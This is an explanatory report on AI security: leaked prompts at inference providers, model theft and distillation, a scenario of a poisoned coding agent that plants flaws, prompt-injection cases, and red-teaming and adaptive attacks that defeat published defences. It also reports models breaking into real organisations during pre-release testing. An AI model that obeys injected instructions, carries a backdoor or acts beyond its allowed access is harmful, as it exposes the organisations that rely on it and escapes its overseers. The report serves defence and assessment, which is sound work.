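CNAS uses token counts to argue that the gains are large. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS writes that, even split among three companies, this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1.

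The exchanges were not split evenly among the companies, however. Lambert's estimate implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's set of examples. CNAS's comparison therefore holds for MiniMax, with 13 million exchanges, but not for DeepSeek, whose R1 model CNAS uses as the benchmark. Many of the tokens may also be repeated background that teaches a model little.

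According to CNAS, nobody has directly measured how much copying helps because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do best on coding and science, which could be because those skills are easy to copy or because developers concentrated on useful skills. CNAS therefore relies on how the companies behave. They are competent companies in a harsh market, and they keep paying for distillation. That is decent evidence that copying helps, but it doesn't show whether copying saves a company two months or a year.

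### Whether a few months' lead is worth protecting

The availability of a nearly equivalent model that is free to download may weaken the case for spending heavily on guarding weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. By that estimate, a thief who stole the weights of a leading model would gain about three months.

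The lag is longer for some abilities that matter to security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put it at six to seven months for hacking in October. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws in their software with the closed model, before everyone else has a model as good at finding them. Raschka's comparison also starts from models already on sale, so a thief who took an unreleased model, like the one the Russian-speaking group wanted, would gain more.

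The lag may also depend on the security that the sceptic thinks is unnecessary. The US agencies accuse Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, of training an earlier one, Kimi K3, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Nobody outside Moonshot can say whether copying is a large part of how it keeps up. If it is, better defences would lengthen the lag, and today's three months would be a poor argument against them. If Moonshot would have kept up anyway, the sceptic is mostly right about general abilities.

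The sceptic's case is strongest for older models because, on these figures, anyone could download a model as good as the stolen one, even at hacking, about seven months after the stolen model's release. But the stolen file would still help attackers work out attacks on that model for as long as the bank kept using it.

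## What a compromised system exposes in business and defence

The theft of a model mainly hurts the company that built it. Customers have more to lose when an attacker reads what they have given the model, changes what it tells them, or stops it working. The cases below are incidents at real organisations, demonstrations in which researchers carried out the attack, or scenarios, which are reasoned guesses about what could happen. The business cases are mostly incidents and the defence cases mostly scenarios. This is only weak evidence that armed forces are safer, because companies often have to tell customers about a break-in, while armed forces publish very little about theirs.

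### How widely AI is used

A fault in an AI system can do more damage as more work depends on it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American companies with 250 or more employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August.

For defence, Banerjee and Aarne cite older figures. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, which was 95% of the federal total. The number of contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their average potential value rose from about $1.1 million to $6.5 million. Potential value is what a contract could eventually pay, so these figures are a better guide to the department's plans in 2023 than to what its staff use now.

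The contracts covered intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and planning, and some of this work involves secrets. *Securing Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a National Security Agency warning about corrupted data in supply chains where AI systems process classified information and support strategic decisions. The White House's June 2026 order to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff should have increased such use. But neither a contract total nor an order shows how many analysts on classified networks rely on a model each day, and how far a fault would spread depends more on that number.

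### Confidentiality: who else reads the prompts

When a loan officer asks the bank's AI assistant a question, the software copies relevant passages from the loan files into the prompt. Anyone who can read the prompt can read those passages without breaking into the document store.

Many customers use open-weight models through a service such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many companies that host the models. Every company that handles a request can see the full prompt and answer, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

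*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos found break-ins at three AI providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored customers' privacy settings. To test what happens to prompts after they are sent, Moore's team sent two million of them to widely used AI services between July and November. Each contained a unique web link and fake login details, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so any attempt to log in with one showed that somebody had read that prompt.

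Dragos detected break-ins at three hosting companies by planting secrets in AI prompts as bait. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the largest. In late October, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods, including about two hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for further credentials and tried to add their own users to the accounts. The companies were also processing ordinary customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

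Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who switches on logging can keep everything customers send. The resellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals working from home. They made single, separate login attempts on Dragos's test servers.

Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", which means a company is not supposed to routinely store prompts or answers.

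An opened link is much weaker evidence of spying than a used key, because security software often opens links automatically. MiniMax gave this explanation on 24 November for similar behaviour by its own systems, saying that its monitoring software had extracted and stored links from some requests and opened some of them. The company said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else. Large American providers' systems had also opened links in Dragos's tests. The explanation is plausible, but it also confirms that MiniMax stored part of some requests marked for zero retention.

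The study can't show what share of all prompts leak. Two hundred keys out of nearly two million prompts is about 0.01%, but a customer who sent a day's work during one of those periods in October could have had all of it exposed. The method also misses any thief who copies a prompt without touching the bait. Dragos sells security services, so it benefits from attention to such findings, but OpenRouter took them seriously. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model), some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

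### More leaks from suppliers

Three other suppliers disclosed incidents in November 2026. The hosting company Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), one of the company's coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. An intruder used it to download a private collection of customers' prompts that the company kept for testing.

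People expose credentials by mistake too. Nguyen cites a 2025 count by the software company JFrog that found more than 25,000 credentials in public repositories, 27% of which still worked.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a break-in at another hosting company, Fireworks AI, exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. The affected users had chosen Notion and may never have heard of Fireworks.

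The third incident shows a limit of confidential computing, which seals off part of a machine's memory from its administrator. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models, and took account details for about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 agents. Those agents were outside the protected environment, but on 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. Confidential computing can confirm that a machine is running the approved program, but this check still passes if the program has a flaw.

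Companies can recover from some of these losses quickly. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to replace whatever had leaked. A bank can replace a password or an access key in minutes, but it can't replace a customer's medical history in a loan file or source code that a competitor has already read.

In a comparable but hypothetical defence case, the ministry's field reports might contain enough detail to identify an informant or show where a unit will be next week. If they leaked, people could die, and the ministry might never learn how the enemy got the information. Running the assistant on a classified network, cut off from the public internet, would remove routers and resellers from the path. Insiders would still be a risk, as would flaws like the one in SGLang, but an outsider would find it much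 harder to reach those flaws or get the data out.

### Many documents behind one assistant

Suppose the bank keeps its files in 20 separate stores of 50,000 documents each. A stolen password to one store exposes 50,000 documents, but if the assistant searches all 20 stores through a single account, stolen credentials for that account expose a million. An attacker who controls the assistant doesn't have to read them all to find what is sensitive. In EchoLeak, injected instructions made Copilot pick out the most sensitive details.

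In August 2025, attackers stole security tokens, which let one program log in to another, from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product. Nguyen reports that the tokens connected to hundreds of Salesforce customer databases and that the breach compromised data from more than 700 companies. The attackers didn't need to fool an AI model because the tokens already gave them access.

The bank can reduce this risk by having the assistant search only with the permissions of the person asking. A clerk's stolen account would then expose only the files that clerk can open. This helps less with senior staff, who can often open almost everything.

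It also helps less in defence, because individually harmless documents can reveal a secret when someone reads them together. For example, an analyst might have access to fuel orders, leave rosters and requests for weather forecasts. None is very sensitive, but an assistant that can search all three might work out the date of an operation in seconds. Access rules based on classifying each document separately don't cover what somebody can infer from the whole collection.

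### Memorised training data

A model can also leak text from its training data. If a passage appears many times in that data, or contains something as distinctive as an account number, the model may learn to predict it almost word for word. Someone who types the opening words may then get the rest. Saeri and colleagues count this as a loss of privacy, along with a model's ability to infer private facts it was not given.

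The chance that a model will reproduce a passage is the product of the chances for each token. Suppose a 16-digit card number takes one token per digit. A random guess has a one in ten chance of getting each digit right, and a one in 10¹⁶ chance of getting the whole number. A model that has memorised the number, and gives each correct digit a probability of 95%, will produce the whole number with probability

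0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

An attacker who asks ten times and sees the same number four times has good reason to think it is real.

The bank's risk depends on what its supplier does with the loan files. If the supplier fine-tuned one model on files from several banks, a user at one bank might extract another's customer records. The ministry would face a similar problem if it fine-tuned a model on classified reports. A document store can check a reader's clearance before opening a file, but a model's weights mix all the reports together, so there is no separate file to restrict. The ministry would have to treat the model as at least as secret as the most secret report in its training data, and deleting a report later wouldn't remove it from the weights. Both cases are hypothetical, and both customers can avoid them by keeping sensitive documents in a searchable store and never training on them.

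### Integrity: wrong answers that people act on

Some wrong answers are noticed quickly. If an attacker tricks a trading agent into buying the wrong bonds, the firm will probably see the loss in its accounts within days, and it can cap order sizes in advance. PromptArmor demonstrated this kind of manipulation in tests that hid attacks in an agent's work on a bond portfolio.

In business, the most harmful errors are often not the ones that attackers most want to cause. Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an image model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. Fraudsters could exploit weaknesses in the model to get refunds they aren't owed. At the hospital, the same weaknesses could leave a tumour undetected for months, but far fewer people would gain from that.

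In defence, the attacker wants the model to make the most harmful errors. Banerjee and Aarne describe scenarios in which a corrupted model makes analysts consistently underestimate an adversary's capabilities, or slants policymakers' briefings towards the adversary's interests. These errors would be hard to notice because an intelligence agency may not learn how many missiles another country had until a war starts, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Meanwhile, analysts would cite the biased assessments in new ones.

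Agencies already have ways to deal with biased human analysts, such as comparing independent sources and asking a second team to argue the opposite case. These methods could catch a biased model too, but they would lose much of their value if both teams used the same one.

Misidentified targets leave the least time for checking. A backdoored weapon that spares vehicles with a certain marking is hypothetical, but in a demonstration on ordinary computers, an altered picture made a model describe a tank as an ambulance. The opposite error, mistaking an ambulance for a tank, could kill civilians before anyone reviewed the image.

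### How one corrupted coding agent could reach thousands of organisations

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of a leading AI company into giving up their credentials. Once inside, they study the filters that remove suspicious text from the training data. They then fill public code repositories with material designed to pass the filters, and the company trains its next coding agent on it.

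The agent works normally for most people. When it recognises signs of American software, such as naming styles that only federal contractors use, it sometimes adds a subtle security flaw. Within weeks, millions of engineers at banks, technology companies, defence contractors and government agencies are using the agent. The Chinese government exploits the flaws to break into financial, military and industrial systems. The AI company takes nine months to discover the corruption, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

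No single customer would be likely to notice the sabotage. Suppose the agent writes 10 million code changes a week and plants a flaw in one of every 10,000. That makes 1,000 planted flaws a week, but a bank that accepts 2,000 of those changes each week would receive only about one planted flaw every five weeks. The bank's engineers would find it among many ordinary mistakes. Nguyen cites a 2025 analysis by the security company Veracode, which found exploitable flaws in nearly 45% of AI-generated code. Coding models have changed a great deal since then, but a saboteur can still hide planted flaws among whatever ordinary errors remain.

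Some steps in the scenario are doubtful. Researchers have planted simple backdoors with a few hundred documents, but it is much harder to make an agent write subtle flaws in one country's software and to make that habit last through the rest of training. The attackers would also have to find the planted flaws in private code that they can't read. The scenario also seems too pessimistic about recovery. It has organisations rewriting years of infrastructure, although code from before the agent's release would not be suspect. They could restore older versions of the most important systems and use a different developer's model to search the newer code for flaws.

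If many organisations depend on one supplier's AI coding agent, a flaw in that agent's code could expose all of them. A conventional attacker has to break into a bank, a contractor and an agency separately, but all three might install this flaw themselves because they trust the agent. A buyer can limit the damage by having people, or a model from another developer, review the agent's code before using it.

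### Availability: a stopped service and a failed mission

Attacks can also interrupt AI services. Nguyen reports that nearly a third of AI-related breaches in 2025 disrupted operations. The response to an attack can cause some of the disruption. NEAR AI had to restore access to its cloud service after dealing with the break-in, and OpenRouter's removals left customers who insist on zero retention with 125 fewer endpoints. During an outage at the bank, loan officers have to read the contracts themselves and customers wait longer. This is expensive, but the bank can catch up on the delayed work.

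A military unit may be unable to recover if an AI system fails during an operation. For example, a drone could lose its target-identification software mid-flight and have to turn back, or a headquarters could lose its summaries of field reports during an attack. DARPA's planned SABER exercises would test similar failures. A defence ministry's supplier might also cut off the service, which would have the same effect without any attack on the system.

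Average reliability is a poor guide to this risk. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If those hours came in one block at a random time, the chance of their overlapping with a given six-hour mission would be

(8.8 + 6) / 8,760 ≈ 0.17%

or about one in 600. An enemy who can cause one outage will choose the six hours that matter. The ministry therefore needs to know how well its staff can work without the assistant, which it can find out by switching the assistant off during an exercise.

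A state could also poison a model so that it runs slowly or reasons badly. Banerjee and Aarne think this is unlikely for now because weapons and their development don't yet depend enough on AI. They expect such sabotage to become more attractive as that dependence grows, and cite Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent for state sabotage of military technology.

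### What large companies disclose

Few large companies tell the public about these risks. Saeri and colleagues examined annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Among the top 100, 15% acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems and 26% acknowledged that AI could cause a loss of privacy. By comparison, 35% mentioned weapons and cyberattacks that use AI, more than twice the share that acknowledged security vulnerabilities.

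For the largest 1,000 companies, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 11.6% acknowledge the privacy risk and 2.4% the security risk. The second estimate is shaky. Each company in the random sample stands for nine, so the result implies that only one of them mentioned AI security:

(15 + 1 × 9) / 1,000 = 2.4%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5% to 6.4%, which is still low.

Nguyen, by contrast, writes that most companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, name AI security as one of their main concerns about adopting AI. Both could be right, because Saeri and colleagues looked at companies worldwide and counted only public statements about particular risks. A company can worry about a weakness without disclosing it. Their sample also leaves out several leading AI developers, which aren't listed on a stock exchange.

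Whether a company makes a disclosure therefore doesn't show how careful it is. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported taking some action on AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to match the action to a risk. A bank choosing a supplier would learn little from such a report. It would do better to ask which companies handle its prompts and how long each one keeps them.

### What the losses cost

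The best-known figures on cost come from companies that sell security. Nguyen cites IBM's estimates that an average data breach costs $4.4 million, that 13% of organisations had AI-related breaches, and that these cost $670,000 more than conventional ones. The extra cost, about 15% of the overall average, may not be due to AI, since early adopters of AI may also be larger or have more complicated systems, which would make any breach more expensive.

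Other large figures cover losses that don't come from compromised AI systems. Nguyen also reports $410 million in losses from deepfake fraud in the first half of 2025, but in these cases criminals deceive people with fake recordings or images, and the victims may have no AI system at all.

The counts reported for the November incidents, such as 100 users, 18 agents and 125 endpoints, are hard to convert into money. Dragos's stolen keys led to empty accounts, so using them cost nobody anything, but the real requests that attackers probably took at the same time could have contained almost anything. The ministry can't put a meaningful price on an exposed informant. The bank can at least estimate its exposure by counting the customer files its assistant can open and calculating the cost of notifying all those customers.

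## How security is tested before deployment

A security assessment is an organised attempt to break a system, followed by repairs and a written account of the risk that remains. The bank needs one for its own version of the document assistant, because the supplier can't test how the bank has connected it to loan files and email. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

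### The steps of an assessment

The testers first write down what they are protecting and from whom. The bank wants to keep customers' files secret and its summaries accurate. Its attacker might be a loan applicant who can upload any number of PDFs but has no account on the bank's systems. The ministry would add a foreign intelligence service that has already stolen an employee's password.

Testers also decide how much to assume the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see the probability it gives each possible answer, and attackers who see only the answers. The loan applicant may see even less, perhaps just a decision letter. But the paper always assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is a long-standing rule in security because designs leak.

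Next, the testers choose their attacks, and software can run many of them. Lempinen and colleagues built a framework that connects to the system, sends the attacks, evaluates each response and writes a report. In their demonstration, it ran 25 scripted conversations designed to get past a model's safeguards, and all nine models tested were vulnerable to some degree.

A language model judged the results and was right 92% of the time. At that accuracy, most of the reported successes can be false when few attacks succeed. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the judge misjudges 8% of both successes and failures, it would report about 88 successes, only nine of them real. A person has to check the results by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did with theirs.

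Security tests need to cover the software around an AI model as well as the model itself. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software flaws and at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the public was already using the product when CAISI tested it.

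AI agents are taking over some of this work. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes agents that choose attacks, run them and write up the findings, and CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. Agents are weaker at multi-stage attacks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of passwords, login sessions and routes between stages. A tester who relied entirely on agents could easily miss an attack chain like CAISI's.

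After the test attacks, the developer repairs the flaws they exposed. Blocking one attack may leave similar ones open, so the developer sometimes has to redesign the defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack, disguised to evade the company's filters, that led it to restructure them. Gekker and colleagues suggest repair deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for serious ones, followed by a retest to confirm that the repair works.

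The retest should also check that the assistant is still useful, because an assistant could avoid obeying malicious documents by refusing all documents. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that cut one attack's success rate from 46% to 0.24%. But with the filter on, the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks under that attack, half as many as without it.

Finally, the testers record what they tried and which attacks still work. At the bank, they might write that two people spent three weeks testing the assistant, that one attack on its document search still succeeds occasionally, and that a named manager has accepted that risk until the next version.

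### Who does the testing

The developer tests first and has the most access, but it has a commercial interest in releasing the product. Outside contractors are more independent, although the developer usually pays them and decides what they may attack. Government institutes have nothing to sell and know more about how hostile states operate.

Outside testers do better work when developers give them more access to the system. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart versions of its models with no safeguards, versions with all safeguards, and the scores its filters assigned to each message. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. OpenAI switched off account bans for the UK testers and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor its products. The UK institute also says that its evaluations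 benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

Outside testers may find it harder to get enough time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that no outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release. By comparison, on RAND's scale, a leading state agency has a year for an ordinary operation.

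A buyer also has to check what the testers were looking for. Much of the institutes' published work with OpenAI and Anthropic concerned misuse, such as whether a user could get help with biological weapons. A bank can learn little from that work about whether an applicant's PDF can hijack its assistant. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the US government's voluntary testing framework as a test of how well models can hack, which also leaves open how well they resist attack. The White House finalised the framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

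The American centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now answer informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Banks can therefore no longer read its test results, even if the tests are as good as before.

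According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models and succeeded with every model. Raconteur concludes that banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations must run their own tests on these systems.

Testing itself has become risky. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen models break into real organisations during routine pre-release tests. The UK institute is now restricting when agents under test can reach the internet and adding live monitoring to stop them.

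### What a clean result means

Imagine that the bank's testers make n independent attempts to hijack the assistant and all of them fail. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true success rate, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

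p ≈ 3/n

If a thousand attempted attacks all fail, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, about six of every 2,000 similar hostile documents sent to the bank would work.

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If the thousand attempts were ten ideas, each reworded a hundred times, the testers would have learned little more than from ten attempts, for which the upper bound is about 26%.

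The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble a random draw from the tested ones, but attackers look for whatever works. Suppose one wording in 10,000 hijacks the assistant. If testers tried 1,000 wordings at random, there is about a 90% chance that all of them would fail, and in that case the testers would correctly report an average success rate below 0.3%. But the bank has to worry about an attacker who finds a wording that works and puts it in every document, because that attacker could succeed nearly every time.

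### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described their attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The attacks worked by trial and error. The attacker wrote an attempt, scored the system's response and then wrote a better attempt. Software did this in some tests, and more than 500 people did it in an online competition. Two of the defences try to keep the model following the user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after the outside material. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each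 defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

These results apply to determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power and tested each defence alone, while a real product usually has several. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An applicant who gets little feedback and has to upload hundreds of PDFs would have a much harder time, so 90% probably overstates the bank's risk from that person. The finding still seriously undermines the original near-zero figures, which came from tests where the attackers didn't try hard enough. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) again points to many defences that looked effective at first and later did poorly against more varied attacks.

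A useful test report gives the success rate along with how many attempts the attacker made, what feedback they received, and how long they took. The March 2026 competition was more informative than a fixed list of attacks partly because participants could keep revising their attacks.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

In a study that Zorz covered, He and colleagues found that when developers train a model to resist the attacks their red teams found, a larger collection of attacks is often no better than a smaller one.

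PISmith and RL-Hammer are automated attack tools that each train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for success. In one comparison, both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that had not appeared in either copy's training. Two of these attacks could revise their attempts about 250 times per task. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct actions instead of learning from rewards. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

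| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection of attacks produced the agent that was hijacked more often. But with 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. Only the first gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, is large, and even that could be partly luck. He and colleagues also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen model, so the hijacking rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary work. The study is good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but much weaker evidence that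 it makes the agent less safe.

Repetition is the likely explanation. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it is rewarded for using it again on the next task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the resulting attacks may learn to resist only one trick, even after seeing thousands of versions of it.

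To check this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the strategy behind each attack, then measured how well the strategies in each collection accounted for attacks from elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, which gets an extra reward for finding a new strategy, reached about 0.60. Nobody has checked the language model's grading against human judgement. He and colleagues also don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap.

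Agents trained with the full PIPETTE method did much better. The attacks that could revise their attempts hijacked them on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. Even the best result, 0 out of 40, is consistent with a true hijacking rate as high as about 7%. Those attacks also relied on a small language model and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so the method has not yet been tested against the kind of attacker that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

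A buyer who hears that a supplier tested its agent against 10,000 successful attacks should ask how many different techniques they contained.

### Audits, proofs and monitoring

An audit examines the company instead of the model. Auditors might check who can copy the weights, whether former employees still have access, and whether anyone reads the security logs. Testers can't learn these things by attacking the assistant. But an audit can turn into box-ticking, and Gekker and colleagues want auditors to test whether controls work instead of just reading the policies. They would also rotate auditors and bar them from selling advice to the companies they audit. Existing audit procedures don't fit some AI risks, such as poisoned training data, and researchers don't yet know whether companies that do well in audits have fewer incidents.

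Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system always has a certain property. It is the only one of these methods that works against an attacker who adapts, because the proof covers every possible input. The bank might prove that the assistant can't open another customer's file while it is reading an application, whatever the PDF contains. It couldn't prove that the summary is accurate, because nobody knows how to define accuracy precisely enough for a proof. A proof also depends on assumptions that a hardware fault could break. Writing verified software has always taken a lot of expert labour, though Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to reduce the work.

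Monitoring after release picks up attacks that the testers never thought of. It also makes trial and error riskier for the attacker. OpenAI reports that, by the end of the UK institute's work, finding an attack that beat all of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse set off many warnings. If bans had been switched on, the company would probably have closed the account before the testers found the attack. This protection is weaker for the bank, because an attacker can practise on another copy of the model and send the bank only the finished attack.

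Public rewards for reporting flaws also allow testing to continue after release. Anthropic finds that these rewards bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complicated attacks.

### What no test can certify

No current test, including the TrojAI programme's detectors, can certify that a model has no backdoor. Tests also cannot show that an assistant will resist an attack technique nobody has invented yet. A result applies only to the system as tested, so it may no longer hold if the supplier replaces the model or the bank adds a new tool.

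An accurate certificate would state which version of the system was tested, how it was set up, which attackers it withstood, and for how long. That may be enough for a bank that has also limited what a hijacked assistant could do. It is not enough for a ministry whose most important attackers are the most capable states, which Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial red team can fully simulate.

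### What experts want built

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better audits seventh in importance and formal verification ninth. Standards for top-level red teaming came second on the list of cost-effective priorities, behind a shared library of security guidance. These standards would set the red team's size, budget and permissions. The team might be given employees' passwords, physical access to buildings and knowledge of how the system works. Without such standards, a company can give its testers too little time, forbid the most dangerous attacks and still announce that it passed the test.

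The ranking divides importance by the effort required and by the number of projects already under way:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Audits actually scored higher than red-teaming standards, at 1.74 against 1.27, but appear only on the importance list. Formal verification scored 0.03.

These rankings are rough. Fourteen people, recruited largely through professional networks, rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 rated a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by about 6.4 points (90/14). Fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth, so two such changes could have moved a project from tenth to first.

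Some authors also have relevant commercial interests. Gekker and two others work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to AI developers, and the other two own shares in it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias, but readers should still be wary of a ranking that places audits and red teaming so high.

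The warning about commercial red teams is more credible because Irregular sells that service. Gekker and colleagues propose that governments run some of these tests themselves, using what their intelligence agencies know about how hostile states attack.

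## Security conditions that developers set themselves

Leading developers publish their own rules for what they will do when tests show that a model has become dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with such rules, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia.

The developer first names a worrying capability, such as the ability to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability during development. Once a model has the capability, or the developer can't rule it out, certain protections must be in place before the developer trains the model further, gives it to staff or releases it. Some protections guard against misuse, such as filters that block harmful requests. Others guard the weights, because a thief can run a stolen model without the filters.

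These rules depend on the harm a model could do, regardless of how vulnerable it is to attack. An assistant that followed the instructions in every hostile PDF wouldn't trigger them if its underlying model lacked the named capabilities. The bank benefits if a developer protects its model weights better, but a published framework is not evidence that the assistant is safe to connect to loan files.

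### Three frameworks compared

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and promised another revision in August 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, or automated research | A "High" or "Critical" level of ability in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking | A "critical capability level" |
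| Security required | Current protections or better (about SL4 is a recommendation to the whole industry) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A recommended security level for each critical capability |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If protections aren't ready | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | No release at High; at Critical, safeguards during development too | No approval for general release |

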